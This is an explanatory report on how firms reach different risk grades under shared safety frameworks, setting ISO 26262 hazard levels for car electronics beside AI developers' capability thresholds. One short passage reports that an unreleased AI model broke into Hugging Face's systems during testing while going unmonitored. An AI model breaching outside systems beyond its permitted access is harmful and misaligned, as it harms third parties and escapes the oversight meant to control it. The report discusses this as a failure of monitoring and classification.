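# How firms reach different risk classifications under shared safety frameworks: car hazard classes and AI capability thresholds

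## How carmakers and AI developers grade risk

Risk classification means sorting dangers into a few grades that determine how much protection each danger gets. Carmakers and their suppliers classify the risks of a vehicle's electronics under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They ask what would happen if the steering, the brakes or an airbag malfunctioned. The companies that build the most capable AI models ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks or greatly speed up AI research. They follow safety frameworks, published policies in which each company states which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

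In both industries, the firm that grades a danger also pays for the protection against it, and firms sometimes give different grades to dangers that look alike. Carmakers all apply the same text, but AI developers each write their own. These texts are similar, but two developers can still disagree before anyone has run a test because the wording they apply is different.

### How a hazard gets its ASIL

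Carmakers grade risk by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. QM, short for quality management, is below A and means that ordinary engineering practice is enough.

A team determines the grade through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in the development of a new function. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes the steps. The team first describes what the function does, but not how engineers will build it. It lists the ways the function could go wrong, using brainstorming, past quality records or field studies. It then considers each malfunction in different driving situations, because a fault that is harmless in a car park may kill on a motorway. Each combination of malfunction and situation that could hurt someone is a hazardous event, and the team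 gives every hazardous event three ratings.

| Class | Severity: how bad is the harm? | Exposure: how common is the driving situation? | Controllability: how easily can people avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never arises | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers manage it |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90 to 99% manage it |
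| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% manage it |
| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often a car is in a situation where the fault would matter, not how likely the fault is, though newcomers often confuse the two. The ratings leave out the fault's likelihood because the ASIL determines how rare engineers must make the fault, with worse hazards requiring rarer faults.

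The percentages are non-binding guidance. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers this stage, puts its advice on rating in an annex marked "informative". A team may also rate exposure by how often a car enters a situation instead of how long it stays there, and the two methods can give different classes for brief, frequent situations such as overtaking. For many situations, teams use values from standard tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry, instead of making their own estimates.

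With the three ratings in hand, the team reads the ASIL from a table.

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
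| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach points out that the table can be reproduced by adding the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. A zero in any rating also gives QM, whatever the total. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, half give QM and only one gives D.

Because the ASIL depends on the sum of the ratings, any disagreement of one class on one rating moves the result by exactly one letter, as long as the result stays above QM. Small disagreements can add up. A team that rates an event S3, E4, C3 gets D, and a team that goes one class lower on each rating gets A. Disagreements can also cancel out. S3, E3, C3 and S3, E4, C2 both give C, so two firms may report the same ASIL while disagreeing about how common the situation is and what drivers can do in it.

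In an invented example, a fault in the electric power steering can turn the front wheels hard to one side without any command from the driver. The team rates severity S3 because the car may cross into oncoming traffic on a fast main road. It rates exposure E4 because cars spend much of their driving time on such roads, and controllability C3 because hardly any driver could correct the swerve in time. The ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. A second team argues that on dry tarmac the steering motor is too weak to overpower the driver's grip, and that the fault causes a crash only on snow. Most cars are rarely driven on snow, so exposure falls to E2, which lowers the sum to 8 and the classification to ASIL B.

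Both teams used the same table correctly but described the driving situation differently. The more narrowly a team defines a situation, the less often it occurs. ISO 26262 prohibits defining situations so narrowly that the ASIL is inappropriately lowered, but each team has to judge what is inappropriate.

Schildbach gives the permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 per billion hours for ASIL B and C, so the argument about snow would allow these failures ten times as often. Each technical requirement also takes the highest ASIL of any safety goal it serves, and all the software on a shared control unit must meet the highest ASIL present unless the engineers can show that the programs cannot interfere with one another.

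ISO 26262 is not law in the United States or the European Union, but a carmaker in court over a defect will want to show that it kept to the state of the art, and the standard is the closest thing to a written record of that. ISO intends companies to build the standard into their own development procedures, which leaves room for each firm's habits. The second edition, published in December 2018, is still current, although ISO has marked it for revision.

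### How an AI model reaches a threshold

An AI developer starts with a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model helps a person cause harm beyond what they could do without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, the tools or knowledge the person would otherwise have. The company's staff may then ask the model expert questions, test it on simulated computer networks, or have people attempt a task with and without its help. Someone must then judge whether the results show the capability that the threshold describes. If they do, the company applies the stronger safeguards and normally reports the tests and the decision in a system card.

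OpenAI went through these steps with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on recent test results and expert opinions. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that the model met the threshold, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

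In those 25 days OpenAI changed the grade from "cannot rule out" to "meets", citing further evidence. A "cannot rule out" grade is common among AI developers but has no counterpart in the car industry, where a HARA always ends in a letter. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Two companies with identical test results could therefore report different grades if one acts on doubt in this way and the other waits for proof.

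The judgement can also determine whether a company monitors a model at all. In August 2026, OpenAI was dealing with another unreleased model, which during testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

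The AI developers' process has no equivalent of the ASIL table. Companies need tests, scores and rules of judgement to decide whether a model has met a threshold. Researchers call choosing these operationalization, and most companies leave much of it open. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared the frameworks of late 2025, it found no clear mapping from thresholds to particular tests or scores at either Anthropic or OpenAI. The exception was xAI, which had set numerical limits, including that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Anyone with the same questions could repeat that measurement, but the institute noted that xAI had not tied the number to any particular way of causing harm, so it is hard to know what a pass would mean. The other companies' thresholds describe a recognisable danger,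 but there is no agreed way to tell when a model has reached them.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) added in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that the model was below the threshold but still published a report on the relevant risks.

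### What AI developers share

The frameworks share a basic structure. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds in it. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, which matters for grading because a test that fails to do so makes the model look safer than it is.

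The EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 now both call for AI developers to define risk thresholds, but neither sets the thresholds itself. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. Senate Bill 53 is a statute that requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. A company with demanding thresholds and one with lax thresholds can therefore both comply, provided that each has written its thresholds down and applies them. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers comes closest to a common rule, but the thresholds that the Future of Life Institute found were mostly qualitative.

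Some companies keep their legal compliance documents separate from the policy that guides their decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and addresses statutory definitions in other documents.

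AI developers' texts also change quickly, so a model that got one grade in January and another in August may have been graded under different rules. Anthropic issued five versions in under five months, from 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, to 3.4 on July 8, and at least two of them changed the wording of a threshold. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 15, 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late 2025 Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 (September 22, 2025), Meta on version 1.1 (July 14, 2025), and xAI on a text of August 20, 2025; any of the three may have issued a newer one since. Carmakers, by contrast, have worked from a single edition since 2018.

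### What a difference in grade can mean

Two firms may grade what looks like the same danger differently for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

The firms may be applying different wording, as AI developers routinely do. For example, OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a comparison world with only the best AI models of 2023. Car firms mostly don't have this problem.

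Firms that apply the same wording, and reason correctly from their own numbers, can still classify a risk differently because they measure it differently. One carmaker might estimate exposure using data from its own fleet, while another uses a published table. One AI developer might spend weeks trying to get the best performance out of a model, while another runs a standard set of questions once.

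Firms can also reach different classifications by judging the same evidence differently. A pure case is hard to find because firms seldom show each other their data, but one from 2026 comes close. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. They disagreed with it about the threshold meant as an early warning, which they thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

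Finally, firms may grade risk differently because their products differ. A heavy van and a small car respond differently to the same steering fault, and one AI model may be better than another at finding security flaws. In these cases the different grades are correct, and a procedure that forced them to match would do harm.

In principle, one can separate these causes by holding each constant in turn. If two teams grade the same product differently, the product can't explain the gap. If they also use the same framework text, the wording can't explain it either, and if they also have the same data, only judgement is left. The car industry can run this experiment easily, since a HARA needs little more than a description of the function and a few people in a room. For AI, a developer would have to be willing to share an unreleased model or its test records.

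### How much agreement to expect

*Reliability and validity of risk analysis* (Aven and Heide, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of reliability, given short names here. Repeat reliability is the degree to which the same team gets the same result when it repeats an analysis. Shared-method reliability is the degree to which different teams agree when they use the same method and data. Free-method reliability is the degree to which different teams agree when they answer the same question but choose their own methods and data.

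Car firms can reasonably hope for shared-method reliability, though ISO 26262 supplies only part of the shared method. The standard fixes the three ratings and the table, but not the traffic data or driving tests behind the ratings. A carmaker and a supplier that pool their data and work on the same function fully share a method, so if they still disagree, the class definitions or the people applying them are at fault. Two rival carmakers with separate data are partway to the free-method case, so one should expect less agreement between them.

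Different AI developers can hope for free-method reliability at best. Even that may be too much to expect, because Aven and Heide assume that the teams are answering the same question, and companies with differently worded thresholds are not quite doing so. Agreement is most likely when a capability is so clearly present or absent that any sensible test would show it. There is little reason to expect agreement close to the threshold, where the grade matters most. Within one company, it is fair to ask for repeat reliability, meaning that the same staff should reach the same answer twice when they assess the same model under the same version of the framework. Shared-method reliability requires an outsider who has access to a developer's evidence and applies that developer's own threshold. METR's review of Anthropic nearly met those conditions, but METR and Anthropic still differed on whether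 the models might have crossed the threshold.

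## The same vehicle fault rated differently across the car industry

There is a little direct evidence that car firms give the same function different ASILs. Hamann, Kriso and colleagues (2011), in *ISO 26262 Release Just Ahead*, wrote that the ASIL of a given product "can vary significantly across the industry", and proposed common classifications for the main automotive components. Their paper appeared that April, when companies had only drafts of the standard, so some of the variation may have come from firms learning a new text.

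Somasundaram and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Unique methodology to cluster and reuse the “Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment”*, describe a similar problem fifteen years later. Companies traditionally carry out a separate HARA for every electronic system or feature, so several teams analyse the same function and similar features get different ASILs. These teams seem to work inside one carmaker and can share data and procedures, which makes their disagreement harder to excuse than disagreement between rival firms. Somasundaram and Vijayakumar propose a single "platform HARA" for each vehicle-level function. The one for steering, for example, would cover electric, hydraulic and mixed systems. A carmaker might then go from more than 100 HARA documents to fewer than 10.

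Both papers mention the inconsistency to justify a remedy, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size. A survey in which several suppliers rated the same hazard would help measure it, but none appears to be public. Secrecy is a likely reason, since Knopf (2019), in *Comprehensive Concept-Phase System Safety Analysis for Hybrid-Electric Vehicles Utilizing Automated Driving Functions*, calls safety analysis of automated driving features "highly proprietary". Even a firm that opened its files might show only a provisional grade, because several teams may discuss an ASIL and change it later in development (*SafetyLens*, 2020).

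### Published ratings of steering faults

The next best evidence comes from the few hazard analyses that researchers and suppliers have published. Several cover electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the driver's effort. The steering wheel stays mechanically connected to the road wheels, so if the motor stops, the driver can still steer, but the steering becomes heavy.

In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues identified four hazards in a generic foundational steering system for the US Department of Transportation. The project's analysts rated unintended sideways movement ASIL D, turning less than the driver wants ASIL C, sudden loss of steering assistance ASIL B, and drag from badly angled rear wheels on a car with four-wheel steering ASIL A.

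The ratings differ between ASIL D and ASIL C because the analysts assumed different speeds and different levels of remaining driver control. For unintended sideways movement, they assumed a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic and rated it S3, E4, C3. For too little steering, they assumed a country road at 40 to 100 km/h. Severity and exposure stayed the same, but controllability improved to C2 because the car was slower and the driver still had some steering. They rated loss of steering assistance ASIL B because they assumed the driver could steer well enough without it.

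Salih (2022), in *Intelligent Performance, Architecture Analysis, Functional Safety Metrics of Automated Steering Systems*, disputes that last assumption, arguing that cars have become too heavy for C2. Salih takes the usual B to rest on S3, E3 and C2, and replacing C2 with C3 raises the grade to C. Salih asked ten men and ten women aged 28 to 44 to turn the steering wheel of a stationary vehicle as hard as they could. The men averaged 18.8 newton-metres and the women 17.9. In a simulation, the torque at a front tyre rose from about 133 to 200 newton-metres as the vehicle's weight increased from 1,000 to 2,000 kg. Salih concluded that a driver without steering assistance would need more than ten times the strength people have.

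The comparison wrongly leaves out the steering ratio, although Salih's own equation divides by it. The steering wheel turns through a much larger angle than the road wheels, so the driver needs much less torque than the wheels do. With a ratio of 15, two front wheels that each needed 200 newton-metres would require about 27 from the driver, or one and a half times what the participants managed. C3 might still be right, especially for drivers older or weaker than the people tested, but the thesis doesn't establish it. *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System* (2020) makes the same argument under the same title as a chapter of the thesis, so it isn't independent support for the rating.

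The speed a team assumes also affects its rating. Quartz (2026) reported that the fault behind Tesla's recall of about 376,000 cars, a loss of steering assistance, made steering harder mainly in low-speed manoeuvres. A team that pictures the fault in a car park will therefore expect harder steering but lighter injuries than a team that pictures it on a fast bend. Carmakers may also use their own methods to test how well drivers keep control. *Development of Evaluation Methods for Steering Loss of Assist* (Badiru, Boatman and colleagues, 2019) describes methods developed at General Motors.

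Electric motors built into the wheels create a related hazard. If one motor produces too much or too little force, the car starts to turn. *ISO 26262*, a case study by Ellims, Monkhouse and Lyon (2018) named after the standard, describes how the British supplier Protean Electric rated such a motor using a 2008 draft of the standard. They assumed a head-on collision on a main road, which gave the highest severity (S3) and exposure (E4), and arrived at ASIL D. But the closest example they found in the draft had controllability C2, and the published table gives only ASIL C for that combination. The paper doesn't reconcile the two ratings.

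| Fault | System analysed | Main assumption | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car moves sideways unasked | Generic power steering | Fast, heavy traffic; very hard to correct | D |
| Car turns too little | Generic power steering | Country road; some steering remains | C |
| Assistance fails | Generic power steering | Driver can steer by hand | B |
| Assistance fails | Power steering in heavier vehicles | Driver is not strong enough | C |
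| One wheel's motor pushes wrongly | In-wheel motor | Head-on collision on a main road | D |

Only the two rows on failed assistance show different ratings for the same fault, and they differ only by one class of controllability. Agreement between published analyses may also mean less than it seems to, because analysts appear to borrow from one another. *Compliance of ISO 26262 Safety standard for Electric Power Assisted Steering System* lists the same four hazards as Becker and colleagues in nearly the same words.

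Analysts can diverge before they rate anything, when they decide which malfunctions are hazardous. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), a study by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examines a feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Its appendices list ways the off switch could fail. The analysts marked "does not deactivate" as hazardous because the driver might not get control back properly. Three lines later, they marked "stuck in activated mode" as not hazardous, although the two descriptions sound like the same fault. A malfunction that a team considers harmless never receives an ASIL.

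### Harm, exposure and the driver

In *Agonising Over ASILS*, Ellims and Monkhouse (2018) examined why they struggled to rate the in-wheel motor consistently. For severity, they could not tell whether to rate the worst plausible outcome or the typical one. The standard's examples include S3 for a collision involving a pedestrian or cyclist on a two-lane road, which suggests the worst case. On that reading, nearly every fault that disturbs a moving car would be rated S3. But the standard also recommends using accident statistics, and its guidance sets S3 at more than a 10% chance of critical or fatal injuries. Across all British accidents the chance is below 10%, so a team that relied on the overall figures might never assign S3.

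The Protean team based the motor's S3 severity rating on a collision in which a car's speed changes by more than 190 km/h. But Ellims and Monkhouse cite crash data in which 87% of vehicles travelling above 80 km/h changed speed by less than 40 km/h.

They also noticed that severity and exposure move in opposite directions. A team that lumps all accidents together gets high exposure and low severity. As it narrows the data to particular kinds of accident, such as cars hitting pedestrians, severity rises and exposure falls. Two careful teams can therefore reach different pairs of ratings from the same accident records. A team that takes severity from the narrow category and exposure from the broad one gets a higher ASIL than either method would give alone.

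Exposure ratings can also be ambiguous. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions the border between two neighbouring classes, one for situations that arise "a few times per year" and the other for those that arise "once a month or more often". The Protean team had a larger problem rating the exposure of a mechanic working on the motor. The standard's examples pointed to E1 or E2 because a car spends little of its life in a workshop, but the team chose E4 because a mechanic spends every working day with cars. For a fault with the highest severity and the worst controllability, E1 gives ASIL A and E4 gives ASIL D.

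Ratings of controllability depend on how a team expects drivers to react. Ellims and Monkhouse found that drivers brake unreliably in an emergency, with reaction times from about a third of a second to more than four seconds. Drivers correct an unexpected swerve much faster because they steer by reflex, as they would in a gust of wind. In 89 trials with Protean's test car, reaction times were generally under half a second. A team that expects the driver to brake will rate the same fault as less controllable than a team that expects the driver to steer.

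The teams must also agree on what counts as losing control. A crash is unlikely until the car has left its lane, but the Protean engineers counted a fault as dangerous once the car reached the edge of its lane. A more tolerant definition would have let them accept larger faults as controllable.

Automation adds another assumption, about whether the driver is paying attention. Becker and colleagues consider this crucial when a car steers and brakes by itself but the driver must watch the road, and they treat attentive and inattentive drivers as separate cases. New ISO guidelines for steer-by-wire systems, which replace the mechanical steering link with electronic signals, give firms a common reference for testing minimum controllability. The guidelines cover only manual driving and exclude hands-free misuse.

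### Why firms prefer a higher or lower ASIL

Systems with a higher ASIL cost more to develop. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) quotes an earlier paper as saying that the car industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" to save money, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent.

Moving from ASIL B to ASIL C adds cost because the design must guard against more faults, although both grades allow the same rate of dangerous random hardware failures. Under ASIL B, at least 90% of the hardware's total failure rate must come from faults that cannot directly break the safety requirement on their own. ASIL C raises this minimum to 97%, according to Salih. The corresponding minimum for hidden faults, which do harm only in combination with a second fault, rises from 60% to 80%. Salih concluded that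 power steering could not reach ASIL C with a single control path and would need a backup, such as a dual-core processor with separate safety monitoring.

Engineers can sometimes split a strict safety requirement between components with lower ratings. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that two independent ASIL B components can together meet an ASIL D requirement. But the components must not fail for the same reason, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* notes that building such a pair greatly increases the cost.

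Two other pressures push ratings up instead. First, ISO 26262 directs assessors to choose the higher class whenever there is "reasonable doubt" about a rating. This guards against wishful thinking, but it also means that a confident team and a hesitant one will grade the same evidence differently. Second, Hamann and colleagues warned that a firm whose ASIL is below the industry norm may face substantial liability problems. After an accident, a claimant could ask why competitors had rated the same hazard higher.

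Hamann and colleagues feared that grading a hazard too high could start an "arms race" with competitors, particularly where nothing about the vehicle required the higher level or the product became no safer. If one supplier offers a component at ASIL D, its rivals may feel obliged to match it, and carmakers end up paying for the extra work.

These pressures give a firm reason to stay close to the industry norm, whether or not the norm is right. But the norm is difficult to know while firms keep their analyses secret. A published list of classifications, such as the one Hamann and colleagues proposed or the examples in SAE J2980, would give firms ratings to follow. Their ratings would then agree, but this would not show that the firms had reached the same judgement independently.

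### Suppliers that do not know the vehicle

Many firms that make safety-critical parts don't know which car their parts will go into. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a component built to assumed requirements. Ellims and colleagues thought this might suit an operating system but not a motor that drives and brakes the car. Protean therefore acted as if it were the carmaker and carried out the whole hazard analysis itself, without a particular vehicle programme.

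The resulting ASIL D rating came with conditions. The team used simulations to find how large a torque error drivers could handle, and designed the motor's electronics around that limit. In later tests on a 2,300 kg car, an error of 600 newton-metres brought the vehicle to the edge of what drivers can tolerate, according to research. Since the limit depends partly on the vehicle, Protean used two of the motor's safety goals only to tell the carmaker what it had assumed, including which types of vehicle the motor suited. The draft standard required suppliers to document such assumptions, but the team found no explicit requirement for anyone to check that they held in the finished car.

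When the carmaker later does its own HARA, its grade may differ from the one the supplier assumed. If the supplier assumed D and the carmaker needs only B, the part is safe enough, but the supplier has done work that this car did not require. The reverse is more serious. A component developed to ASIL B lacks the design features and evidence required for D, so the supplier has to redo part of the development or the carmaker has to add an independent safeguard. A supplier that hopes to sell one component to many carmakers therefore has a reason to assume the highest grade any of them might ask for, even though most would rate the hazard lower.

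### Differences that the vehicle justifies

Schranner and colleagues offer a way to separate real differences between vehicles from differences of opinion. They argue that severity and controllability depend on the vehicle, while exposure does not, because variants of the same product meet the same driving situations. Their example is a fault that makes the engine deliver full power unasked. On a straight road with normal grip, they take exposure to be E4 from the German industry's catalogue. In a right-angled turn on a slippery city street it is E3. These values hold for every variant, but the danger does not. For the slippery turn, they compare variants with the ratio

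P = (F_side² + F_drive²) / F_grip²

where F_side is the force that keeps the car on its curve, F_drive is the force from the engine, and F_grip is the most the tyres can transmit. They calculate it separately for the front and rear wheels. Above 1, the tyres slide and the car leaves its path. A variant with a stronger engine may exceed 1 where a weaker one stays below it, and can then deserve worse ratings for severity and controllability.

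Firms can use this to question a disagreement. If two carmakers rate the same fault C2 and C3, a difference in weight, power or steering should explain it. If they rate the same driving situation E3 and E4, the car's engineering doesn't justify the difference, although a delivery van and a sports car may be driven on different roads. By this test, Salih's higher grade for heavy vehicles is a legitimate kind of difference, but its size remains unproven. Whether to rate typical or worst-case injuries, or to count the car's hours in a workshop or the mechanic's, depends on how each team reads the standard.

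Schranner and colleagues recommend that carmakers find the most dangerous variant and apply its ASIL to the whole group, rather than grade each variant separately. This is simpler and errs on the side of safety, but it gives less dangerous variants a stricter grade than they need. Somasundaram and Vijayakumar's proposed platform HARA would involve the same trade-off wherever the systems it covers behave differently.

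ISO 26262 gives little help in deciding who is right when differences between vehicles do not explain a disagreement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that the standard never states how much risk is acceptable, although a rough figure can be derived from its requirements. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a review for the US regulator, suggested defining "unreasonable risk" precisely and running experiments to collect better data on exposure and controllability. Better data would reduce disagreement, but Schranner and colleagues expect that even with good tables, assessors will still differ from one another and from their own earlier ratings.

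## An experiment in which twelve experts rated the same two hazards

Published hazard analyses can disagree because the vehicles, the data or the analysts differ. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) held the vehicle and the data constant by giving twelve practitioners the same vehicle description and asking them to rate the same two hazards four times. Halfway through, the researchers gave them written rules for choosing the ratings, to see whether their ratings would converge. If the rules worked, they would be a more practical safeguard than having a second team check every analysis, which the researchers thought carmakers had neither the time nor the staff to do.

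Eight of the twelve were specialists in functional safety, the field that ISO 26262 covers, and had taken part in international committee discussions about the standard. The other four were engineers who applied it in their development work. Two of the twelve worked for carmakers, seven for direct suppliers to carmakers, two for companies further down the supply chain and one in research. All came from Europe or North America. They knew the standard well, so any disagreement among them is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with it.

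The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. It had no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver, only an emergency stop button. The two hazards were the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it should not. Both came from a full safety analysis for UK Autodrive, a British project. Other experts had carried out that analysis with much more information about the pod than the participants received. The researchers asked the participants to assume that ISO 26262, which covers passenger cars, also applied to the pod.

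### Four rounds of ratings

The participants sat in three groups of four, and each group chose a moderator. In every round, a group had 25 minutes to agree on severity, exposure, controllability and the resulting ASIL for both hazards. In rounds one and two, the groups had only the standard's definitions and ASIL table. Before round three, the researchers handed out the rules and explained how to use them. They told participants not to question whether the rules were valid, but left them free to interpret the wording.

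The researchers shuffled the groups before rounds two and four so that each table had at least two new people, but the moderators stayed at their tables. The groups were identical in rounds two and three, which lets readers compare the same people's ratings with and without the rules.

| Round | Groups | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
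| 2 | Shuffled | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Same as round 2 | Yes | Three different classes, at most two apart | Three different classes, at most two apart |
| 4 | Shuffled again | Yes | Up to two classes apart | A, A, A |

In round one, no two groups agreed on either hazard. The second group rated the collision one class higher than the first group did, but rated the unwanted braking one class lower, so differences in overall caution do not explain the disagreement.

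In round two, two of the three groups agreed on each hazard. They rated the collision ASIL C, while the third group rated it QM. For ASIL C but not QM, the standard strongly recommends extra work, such as running both the finished code and the design model and comparing their results.

### How the rules worked

The severity rule depended on what the pod hit and how fast the pod and the other party were moving. For a pedestrian, groups looked up the class in this table.

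| Pod's speed | Pedestrian below 2 km/h | Pedestrian below 6 km/h | Pedestrian below 12 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11 km/h | S0 | S1 | S1 |
| 11 to 16 km/h | S1 | S2 | S2 |
| Above 16 km/h | S2 | S3 | S3 |

Similar tables covered cyclists, other vehicles and fixed objects. The controllability rule used how hard the pod can brake, its distance from the obstacle, its speed, and the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course or speed). A pod got C3 if it had weak brakes, was travelling above 16 km/h, and was less than 6 metres from the obstacle with less than one second to collision. It got C1 if it had strong brakes and was more than 6 metres away with more than two seconds to collision.

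Under these rules, the groups had to judge the inputs that determine a class, rather than the class itself, and they did not have those inputs. The first hazard was the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but its description did not include how fast either was moving. If the pod is travelling at 20 km/h, the severity is S2 when the pedestrian is standing still and S3 when the pedestrian is walking towards the pod at 5 km/h. In round two, without the rules, all three groups had rated the collision S3. In rounds three and four, two groups chose S2 and one chose S3, as one would expect if they had assumed different pedestrian speeds.

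Controllability left even more room for disagreement. Because the task didn't fix the braking strength, distance or time, the rule could give C1, C2 or C3 at speeds above 16 km/h. Combined with S2 or S3 and the highest exposure class, E4, these allow every grade from ASIL A to ASIL D. A group that followed the same rules but assumed the pod was moving very slowly towards a stationary pedestrian would get S0 and therefore QM.

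### Gaps in the rules

The researchers had identified eight factors that affect severity, but they shortened the list to fit the workshop. They removed several factors whose effect on severity nobody had yet measured in experiments, including the slope of the road and whether the collision is head-on, from the side or from behind. They did not foresee that the participants, who knew as experts that the type of collision matters, would make their own assumptions about it.

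The severity rating for unwanted braking depended heavily on such an assumption. A pod that stops suddenly is likely to be hit from behind, but the severity tables describe an oncoming object. For a collision between a pod travelling above 16 km/h and another vehicle, the tables give S1, S2 or S3 depending on the other vehicle's speed. Each group had to decide whether that row applied to a car approaching from the rear and how fast the car was going, or consider a different accident, such as a passenger falling inside the pod. Two groups rated the severity S1 in every round. The third rated it S1 and then S2 without the rules, and S3 and then S2 with them.

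The tables also had a hole where cyclists were concerned. They stopped at 20 km/h, a speed that many cyclists exceed.

Some of the controllability classes are hard to defend. For a pod with strong brakes, travelling below 11 km/h and more than 6 metres from the obstacle, the rule gave C0 if there were one to two seconds left to react and C1 if there were more than two. More time to react should not make a collision harder to avoid. The difference matters because C0 always leads to QM. The instructions allowed an expert who noticed the problem either to follow the table or to read it in a way that made more sense. The researchers' notes from the discussions also show that the groups found the method hard to apply.

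Controllability is hard to define for the pod in any case, because it has no driver. Passengers might reach the emergency stop button, and a pedestrian might jump aside, but the rule mostly measured how well the pod itself could stop. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, likewise found that engineers need to re-examine controllability when a person and an automated system share control. Experts might agree more readily about a conventional car, so the workshop probably isn't a good guide to how much they would disagree about power steering.

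### The rating that had no rule

The researchers wrote no rule for exposure because their own analysis and that of independent experts had led them to expect all twelve experts to choose E4. But for the collision, the exposure ratings varied more than the ratings for severity or controllability.

Exposure is also the most likely explanation for the largest disagreement of the day. All three groups in round two rated the collision S3. With S3 and E4, the lowest possible grade is ASIL B, unless a group chooses C0 (controllable in general). The group that arrived at QM must therefore have chosen C0 or, more plausibly, a much lower exposure class. A lower class could be reasonable, because a pod in a pedestrian area is near people on almost every trip but seldom has someone a few metres ahead in its path, and either description could count as the driving situation.

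Other researchers had already warned about this rating. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) says that accurately predicting exposure is one of the harder parts of determining an ASIL, and that the standard's example tables may lead to a class that is too high. Kemmann (2015), in *SAHARA*, attributed inconsistent estimates to the ordinary language analysts use to describe driving situations, and proposed building the descriptions from a fixed set of terms.

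The groups did not change their exposure ratings between rounds two and three. Their disagreement about exposure would therefore still have affected the final grade for the collision, even if the new rules had completely settled severity and controllability.

### What the participants asked for

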